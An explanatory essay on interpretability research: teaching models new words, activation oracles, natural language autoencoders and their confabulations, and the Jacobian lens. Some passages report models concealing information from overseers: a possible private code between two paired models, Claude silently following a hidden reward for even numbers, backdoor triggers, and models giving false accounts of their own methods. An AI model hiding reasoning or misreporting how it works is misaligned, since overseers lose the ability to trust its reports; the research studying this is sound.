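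Hewitt and colleagues doubt that an exhaustive map of a network's parts, which others hope for, would work for very large models. They draw a comparison with the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system but still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. Hewitt and colleagues also do not think the most detailed explanation is always best, since nobody would want to explain a network by the atoms in its computer chips.

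They concede to people who think existing words are enough that it may be possible to describe any concept in those words, though the description could be "long and cumbersome". But they object that people could not communicate well if they had to repeat such a description every time they mentioned the concept, as they would have to do for houses without the word "house". They therefore argue only that existing vocabulary is too clumsy for regular use, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

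This brings the two sides quite close together. Code as long as the Linux kernel is readable largely because programmers name its parts and reuse the names. A long explanation of a network would need names for the same reason, and each could be defined in existing words. The real disagreement would be over concepts that someone could usefully name but nobody could define.

A new word may also not help with some concepts. English can add a word for a predicate as strange as "grue". But if a machine's contents had the deeply foreign structure that Eklund considers possible, a word for one of them would have no obvious place in an English sentence.

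### How to teach a model a new word

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns each token into its embedding before doing anything else. Hewitt and colleagues use this to teach a model a new word in four steps:

1. They add a new token to the vocabulary and give it an embedding, usually copied from an existing word.
2. They write prompts that contain the new word, such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the word. They pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
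3. They freeze the model and adjust only the new embedding until the model prefers the responses that show the concept.
4. They use the word in new prompts, alone or with other words.

Training therefore changes a few thousand numbers and leaves the model's billions of weights unchanged. If nobody uses the new word, the model behaves exactly as before. Textual inversion does much the same for image models.

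For each pair of responses, let g⁺ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the response that shows the concept, and g⁻ how much it has raised that of the other. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻)) − log σ(βg⁺),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The first term rewards a bigger gap between the two responses. On its own, it would be satisfied if g⁺ were −1 and g⁻ were −5, although both responses had become less likely. The second term discourages this by rewarding a higher g⁺, and the researchers found that training was much more stable with it.

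In the first experiments, they taught three words to Gemma 2B, a small open model. One word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. When asked for 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, the model never produced an answer of the requested length with "ensure" but often did with the new word.

Another new word stood for variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would have a 69% chance of success within ten tries, but Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply. In both experiments, the new word conveyed a human concept to a machine.

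The third word went in the other direction and was meant to stand for whatever Gemma considers good. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 for answers written when they asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones, although they had never trained the word with "not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe.

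The difference in ratings is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The refusal is more informative because Hewitt and colleagues noticed that Gemma tended to give low ratings to answers that refused a request or disagreed with the question's premise, even when this was justified. Its ratings therefore partly reflect something like "goes along with the question", which is easy to say in English. The new word could produce such answers on demand, but people learned its meaning by reading examples and describing what the examples had in common.

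### Asking a model to define its word

A model that can follow a new word may also be able to describe what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this with a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They call the model's description a self-verbalization. Because the description could be made up, they check it by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaves the same way. They call this check a plug-in evaluation.

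They trained words for seven simple concepts on 700 questions each. They then asked Gemma for synonyms, and separately asked it twelve open-ended questions about each word. A stronger model summarised the answers in a longer description. The table shows how far each version moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
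|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions did far better than single words, which supports the view that existing words can express a lot if people use enough of them. Excluding the concept of using "like" often, the long descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. The long description of that concept failed because the model, or the summary of its answers, missed it, not because of a limit of English, since "use the word 'like' a lot" expresses the concept perfectly.

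A high score does not guarantee an accurate description. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, make spelling mistakes and perhaps refuse to engage. According to the table, this produced answers that a judge rated about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training examples. Overshooting the training examples raised the description's score because the plug-in evaluation measures only whether answers are wrong, not whether they are wrong in the same way.

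In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They took this for a mistake, but tried "Give me a lack answer" anyway. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median answer from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently but seem to people unrelated to the concept.

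In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, Hewitt adds that "lack" reproduced the curt tone of the new word's answers better than a request for a single sentence did. So "lack" may capture something about the examples that the researchers' label missed. But "curt" would be an obvious English word to try for that quality, and the odd synonym doesn't show that the concept is unusual.

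Some of the other strange synonyms may be left over from the word whose embedding was used to start training. The embeddings for four of the concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, started as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unique" and "unmatched" for the flattery word, and "small" and "tiny" for the wrong-answer word. Its synonyms for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. Training the same concept from several different starting words would show which synonyms come from the concept itself.

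The seven concepts are also human ones, which the researchers described in English to create the training examples. A better test of machine concepts is a word they trained to mean "more probable according to Gemini". People have no everyday concept of this, and it is hard to recognize from a few examples. Gemma succeeded 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the trained word.

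Even this concept may be less alien than it sounds. Hewitt and colleagues had also trained a word for short answers, and using that word alone produced a more probable answer 72% of the time, slightly more often than using the word for probable answers. They argue that the word for probable answers doesn't just mean "short", because when they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short. But only 24% of those answers were more probable. Much of what the word conveys could therefore be brevity, which someone who knew only its special name would be unlikely to guess.

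### A handle or an understanding

A person can use a new word for a machine concept without fully understanding the concept, much as a customer who can't read a menu can order dish 14 and get the same meal every time. The customer may not know what is in the dish or whether another restaurant serves it. Similarly, a person who uses Gemma's word for a good answer will get answers that Gemma rates highly, but may not be able to recognize such answers.

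It seems more accurate to say that people who type the word into a prompt can refer to Gemma's concept than that they have it. One could argue that this use makes the concept a human one by Freiesleben's standard, since the person uses the word and the model responds appropriately, but only the model determines which answers fit the concept. If two people disagreed about whether an answer was good in Gemma's sense, they would have to run Gemma to settle it.

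The grandmaster study is almost the reverse case. Although the players had no names for AlphaZero's concepts, they got better at finding its moves themselves, so they could use at least part of what they learned on their own. But without names, they could not easily have discussed a concept with each other or asked AlphaZero for more positions of the same kind.

A name can still be useful before anyone understands what it refers to. Wilhelm Röntgen called the rays he discovered in 1895 "X" because he did not know what they were. The name let other scientists compare their results, and the explanation came later. A word for a machine concept also lets people run experiments that are difficult with an unnamed direction in the activations. They can ask the model for more of the concept, less of it, or a mixture with something familiar, and look for a pattern in the results.

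Whether this produces understanding depends on what people can do afterwards without the model. In a direct test, people would experiment with a new word, then see pairs of new answers and predict which one the model would choose for that word. Some pairs should distinguish the concept from the most similar familiar one, for example by pairing a short but improbable answer with a long but probable one. Hewitt and colleagues measured how models respond to the new words and to the models' own definitions, but not how well people could apply either.

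Self-verbalization could supply the definition that a handle lacks, but it isn't yet reliable enough. Hewitt says nobody has worked out when models can accurately describe what they learned from examples. A definition that changes the model's behaviour may also be useless to a person, as "lack" was until the researchers tried it. If people didn't already have the concept, they would have no familiar label like "single-sentence" to show them that the definition was wrong.

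## Rebuilding activations from a written description, 2024 to 2026

A model's definition of its own concept is hard to check if nobody already has the concept. One way to check it without knowing the right description beforehand is to have a second model rebuild the activation from the description alone, then compare the result with the original. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that this method recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in a language model's activations from at most a few hundred words of text. Other groups have since repeated the work on smaller models with similar scores, but they also found that most of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text the model was processing.

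### Asking questions about an activation

Earlier methods relied on questions. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a reader model receives another language model's activations and answers a question about them. Its training examples come from conversations where the researchers know the answer. For example, they instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the reader to mention quantum mechanics when asked how the assistant engages the user.

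Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. In one test, the model under study had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

But a correct answer from an oracle may reveal little about the model. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just processed, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, to test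 models that read activations. A LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary Llama 3.1 given only the text. For a second model, the figures were 61% for the reader and 68% for the text alone. In a further test designed to distinguish the reader's knowledge from that of the model under study, the answers often reflected the reader's.

The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an oracle can guess when asked whether a model represents its user as a Russian speaker. Their own oracles' scores changed by up to 10% when they reworded a question. They propose a method that doesn't use questions.

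### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same design two months earlier in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*.

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. A fresh copy of the model has not been trained on activations in that position, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists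 from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.

From then on, training needs no more summaries. Each round has four steps:

1. The original model, which doesn't change, processes a text. The researchers record its activation at one token, in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of this activation.
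3. The reconstructor, which has only the text of a description, produces its best guess at the activation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a good guess, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor's guesses.

If h is the real activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, the training minimises

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²,

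where |h − ĥ|² is the squared distance between the two. The verbalizer also incurs a penalty if its choice of words drifts too far from what it was after the warm start. The warm start and this penalty are all that keeps the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

To make the loss easier to interpret, researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

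FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose, ignoring the scaling, that there are only two activations, (6, 2) and (2, 6). Their average is (4, 4), and each is at a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8 from it. If the reconstructor guesses (5, 2) for the first and (2, 4) for the second, the squared errors are 1 and 4, so the loss is 2.5. The FVE is 1 − 2.5/8 ≈ 0.69.

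After the warm start, FVE was typically about 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, with descriptions of under 500 tokens. Short labels do much worse. When Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor the labels of SAE features, its output was almost always a poor match for the feature's direction. They suspect their method is partly to blame, since a reconstructor learns to rebuild whole activations rather than single features.

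### Checking for a private code

The two models could in principle develop a code. If the verbalizer used "notably" for one kind of activation and "importantly" for another, the reconstructor could learn the difference, but people would not notice that these words carried information. FVE would then measure how well the models pass information to each other, not how much the English expresses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting descriptions in ways that should disrupt it but preserve the meaning. They paraphrased the text, reordered its points and translated it into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. So the reconstructor seems to use mostly the ordinary meaning of the text.

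Two later studies of a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B support this. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a model outside the pair reword the descriptions. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as swapping in a different conversation's description, although one in 20 moved it more than 25% as far. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words.

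However, when Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known, the reconstructor in all five standard runs came to depend on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of that wording, which suggests that the first reconstructor and the model that wrote the descriptions had developed a private code.

Other rewrites in the Anthropic study, which removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent or condensed it into two or three sentences, did lower FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both changes remove information. But the drop after removing contradictions also means that they were useful to the reconstructor. If a description gives three incompatible guesses about the next word, for instance, the reconstructor may be able to combine them, while a person wouldn't know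 which to believe. The best text for reconstruction is therefore not the best text for a human reader, and writing quality declined steadily during training.

### False details

In one description from the Anthropic study, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Such confabulations are common. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) found that, for Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about the text's themes, 28% of claims about named people, places or things, and 24% of claims about other details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the text didn't mention.

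The released NLAs for open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in descriptions from four of them. These figures may somewhat overstate the error rate, because the judge compared each claim only with the text and could have marked correct claims about what the model was going to write next as unsupported.

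Studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. In three open models, Lek and colleagues found that false claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose. Zhang and Turner, who trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. In an NLA they had deliberately started on false statements, the share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that the accuracy of claims about the text improved early in training, as did everything else it measured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so one might have expected a clearer improvement in all these studies.

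Verbalizers may give false details partly because the activation doesn't contain the true ones. Dingeto used linear probes on the Qwen activations and recovered the general subject of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts. If an activation indicates only that the text is about a girl with some apples, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed summaries has to invent the rest. In Chalnev's examples, the verbalizer changes Alice's name to Sarah and gives the number of apples as 5, 6 or 10.

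A wrong detail can also be informative. Lek and colleagues quote a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they share several letters with the right one, so they could still help a reconstructor.

The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same type lowered FVE by 0.22, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. Yet about 90% of the original details were false. This is a single author's result on one main model, and it seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that only about 2% of specific claims made a measurable difference to reconstruction. But Dingeto changed one claim at a time, and his test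 often missed information that he knew the activation contained. Both findings could be true if each detail has a small effect and these effects add up.

Confabulation doesn't seem to be necessary for good reconstruction. When the post added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the text, the share that did rose from 12% to 42%, and FVE stayed at about 0.42. Bazzani and Mossing also made descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims, with little harm on most of their other tests. They used this reward only briefly at the end of training, because longer use made the text vague and full of hedges. At least some of the falsehoods therefore come from what the training rewards, and aren't evidence about what English can express.

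### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times, as if Claude Opus 4.6 had already chosen a rhyme for the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ. They then changed the model's activation h at the end of the line to

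h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The test succeeded only about half the time, however, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of words into a change in the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a direction built from the word "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" even if it had never planned to write "rabbit". Anthropic researchers had earlier found the same kind of planning in another Claude model with a different method, which is independent evidence for the plan.

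A second experiment avoids part of this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, and used the difference to steer the model as before. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit changed the supposed reason for the answer without supplying the answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

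Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice but question whether it is a belief about the reward. The activation could also be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases.

### The part that is lost

If FVE is 0.6 to 0.8, the reconstructor fails to recover 20% to 40% of the variation. This gap has at least four possible explanations, so it is not necessarily the share of a model's internal state that words cannot express.

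Some of the missing part may be noise, meaning variation that doesn't affect what the model does. This is plausible, since setting most of a network's neurons to zero had little effect in the experiment by Tigges and colleagues. A direct test would be to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. If they hardly changed, the missing part would not matter much, at least for ordinary text.

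The descriptions may also be too short to hold the fine detail. An activation of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. If they varied independently, by similar amounts and along a bell curve, information theory says that an FVE of 0.75 would require at least one bit per number, or 3,584 bits. At about 1.66 bits per token, the rough estimate used earlier for readable prose, that would take about 2,200 tokens. The released NLA for this model reaches about 0.75 with at most 150. The numbers must therefore depend heavily on each other, so a few words about the subject and the current token determine many of them at once. But the same theory implies that further gains take more and more bits. Going from 0.75 to 0.94 would take at least as many bits as reaching 0.75.

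Insufficient training probably also explains some of the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by roughly the same amount. This trend must end eventually because FVE cannot exceed 1, but they do not report that it had ended. Zhang and Turner reached an FVE of 0.70 with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used to reach 0.75 on the same model, and they attribute the difference to the amount of data.

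Finally, activations may contain information that words cannot express, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this possibility speculative. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. One result suggests that text can capture more than the most obviously word-like part of an activation. According to the forum post on confabulation, about 95% of the improvement in reconstruction during training lay outside the J-space, the part tied to single words the model is disposed to say.

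Researchers could help separate these explanations by training the same pair of models twice with the same length limit, once using readable text and once allowing any string of tokens. If the unrestricted pair reached 0.95 and the readable pair 0.75, the readability requirement would account for the gap of 0.20. If both stopped at 0.75, the cause would be the length limit or the training. Even a gap of 0.20 would not prove that English cannot express the rest, because the readable descriptions all imitate one style of summary, and another style might do better.

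### Why a high score can mislead

An experiment by Zhang and Turner provides the clearest evidence that FVE cannot settle what a description captures. They asked Claude to write false statements for an NLA's warm start, and used the normal summaries for a control. After the warm start, the NLA trained on false statements had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the control. By the end of training, it had almost caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible.

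This is partly because Claude's false statements nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. A typical description has three paragraphs, and the last is about the current token. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on this last paragraph alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score may therefore come from identifying the current token and what is likely to follow it, which a person could learn by reading the text.

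Training does remove words that are useless for reconstruction. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. It disappeared from the descriptions during the first 12% of training. A sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping to reconstruct the activation, whereas a false statement that varies with the activation can be as useful as a true one.

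Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still give a wrong account of it. In the same way, a library's shelf mark is enough to find one book among millions but doesn't tell anyone what happens in the book.

Denamganaï tried to measure the difference. The reconstructor reproduced an activation better from its own description than from one written for another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original did better only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance because the test used just 35 conversations. The study also assumes that the original descriptions are true. Many claims in these descriptions are false, so many of the changed claims were probably wrong already, and there would be no reason to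 expect a better reconstruction from them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that one word has little effect on the reconstruction than that the reconstructor can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

FVE also counts all variation equally, whatever its effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose the topic, the style and the current word account for 99% of the variation in a model's activations, and whether the model is about to refuse a request accounts for the other 1%. A description that covered the first three perfectly but omitted the refusal would score 0.99, while one that mentioned only the refusal would score 0.01, even though the second might be more useful to someone who wanted to predict what the model will do.

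Lek and colleagues use a small example to show another reason the score can miss useful information. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without a description, a reconstructor that always guesses "right" has a squared error of 2, 2, 4 or 0, which averages 2. A description of the activation as horizontal leaves only left and right, with errors of 4 and 0, which still average 2. The description rules out half of the possibilities, but the score doesn't improve because the best single guess depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities.

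Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to reward this kind of information. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets the description and a blurred copy of the activation, and has to remove the blur. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because a blurred point between "up" and "right" must have started out as "right". The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs they trained themselves in the standard way. The last two columns show how accurately a judge model classified the original text from the description alone.

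| Model | Unsupported or false claims, standard | Unsupported or false claims, Flow-NLA | Correct classifications, standard | Correct classifications, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The descriptions became more accurate and remained just as useful, though most of their claims were still unsupported.

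Even standard training makes descriptions more informative, up to a point. Lek and colleagues tested whether descriptions could distinguish between closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and found clear improvement in the first few hundred training steps. For Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, accuracy at classifying texts from their descriptions rose only from 83% to 86% over all of training.

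Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also reveal what the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a passage was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. With nearly every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. This partly answers the objection that such descriptions only repeat the text, although Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone.

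They also tracked these and other abilities during training, and all of them improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the period of a passage and how the model was solving mathematics problems, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information was in the activations but did little to help rebuild them, so the verbalizer used the space for other information. An NLA with a lower FVE may therefore be better for finding out how the model solved a problem.

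## Which part of its own activity a language model can put into words, 2026

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations from outside, but models also describe themselves, for example when a user asks one how it reached an answer. These accounts seem to draw on only part of what the model computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a way to find that part. The paper reports that it makes up less than a tenth of the activations in Anthropic's Claude models by one measure, yet largely determines what the models can report.

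### Directions for words a model might say

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Pushing an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation has three steps:

1. The researchers run about 1,000 short texts through the model and record the activations at every layer.
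2. For each token, they calculate how a tiny change to its activation would change the last layer's activations at that token and at every later one.
3. They average the results over all the tokens and texts.

In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation for token t′. If activations have 4,000 numbers, J_ℓ is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 entries. Each entry gives the average effect of one number in layer ℓ on one number in the last layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this table and then apply the model's own output step:

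scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ),

where norm rescales the result and W_U turns it into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores form a list that people can read.

The average matters because a change can make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Suppose one change raises the score for "coffee" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three texts. Another raises it by 0.9 in the first text but lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5 in the others. The first change averages 0.2 and the second 0, so only the first counts as a general disposition to say "coffee".

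An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the activation, without J_ℓ. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two methods on a small 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, shortly before "eight".

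A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combining any number of word directions could produce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only the points that can be reached by adding a few word directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. An activation's J-space part is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that part. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, only one word direction can be used at a time, "coffee" points along (1, 0), and "cup" points along (0, 1). The activation (1, 5) then has the J-space part (0, 5), which is "cup" with a strength of 5, and the remainder (1, 0).

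### A small part with a large effect on reports

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, these account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a single concept's representation lies in the J-space. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance.

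They then tested which part of a concept vector affects what the model reports. For example, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. They repeated this for 14 categories, swapping either the pure word directions, the J-space parts of the concept vectors or the remainders. In a similar experiment, they tested silent reasoning with questions such as how many legs does the animal that spins webs have. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal was named in the question or the answer.

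| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Final answer changed to fit the new intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Pure word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The researchers chose the direction for "rugby" because it makes the model say "rugby", which partly explains the 88%. The reasoning results are more surprising because the model never says the word they swapped. The last row suggests that the remainder affects reports only when later layers use it to put the concept back into the J-space.

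The comparison on reports gives the J-space part an advantage in one respect. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, but a part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the whole vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the scaling enlarged it about four times relative to the remainder. The result shows that the J-space part has much more effect for its size, which is a weaker claim than that it has more effect than the remainder at its natural size.

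The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the human brain, in which most processing is unconscious and people can report only what enters a small shared workspace. Two neuroscientists who developed that theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) with colleagues. It is one of three outside reviews that Anthropic published with the study. They call the finding a landmark because it provides a detailed version of their theory that researchers can test. They also point out that the division emerged during training without anyone designing it. But they list major differences from the brain, including the model's lack of a body and of lasting memories of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

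### Using a property without naming it

A model can use a property of a text without having the word for it in its J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next. When researchers asked it beforehand to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten words anywhere in the passage. When they asked it beforehand what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage. The results were similar for a passage's tense, its tone and whether it used British spelling.

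Line length is an even clearer case. An earlier study worked out how a Claude model tracks the number of characters in a line to decide where to break it. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with line breaks, although it broke the lines at about the right place. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46", or "65" with the swap. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered "F", or "S" with the swap.

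A language model doesn't put some of what it computes into words by default, but can do so when asked. If a researcher finds no word for a concept in the J-space, the model may still have the concept and may be able to name it if asked.

However, these experiments don't show that the model translates its existing activity into words, because it could work out the answer from the passage after reading the question, as a person would. The answer "adjective" might then describe the text correctly without drawing on whatever the model uses to predict "unacceptable". The properties in these tests also all have ordinary names and are easy to recognize, so it is much less clear that asking would help with something like the twisting curve on which the earlier Claude model represented its character count.

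A model can also do a task without using a word that is in its J-space. In eight passages whose language was never stated, the name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" there made the model identify a Spanish passage as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted.

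In another experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe that detects real Python code from activity outside the J-space hardly changed. The instruction had changed the part of the activation that the model can report, apparently without changing its underlying representation of the code. If the model's reports come mainly from the J-space, they can be wrong about the rest of the activation.

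### When a model explains its own method

Language models can give false accounts of their own methods. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked a Claude model to add numbers and then explain how it did so. The model described the textbook method, which had little to do with the circuits that produced its answer. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to choice blindness experiments, in which people choose one of two photographs, are handed the other without being told, and then often explain why they preferred it.

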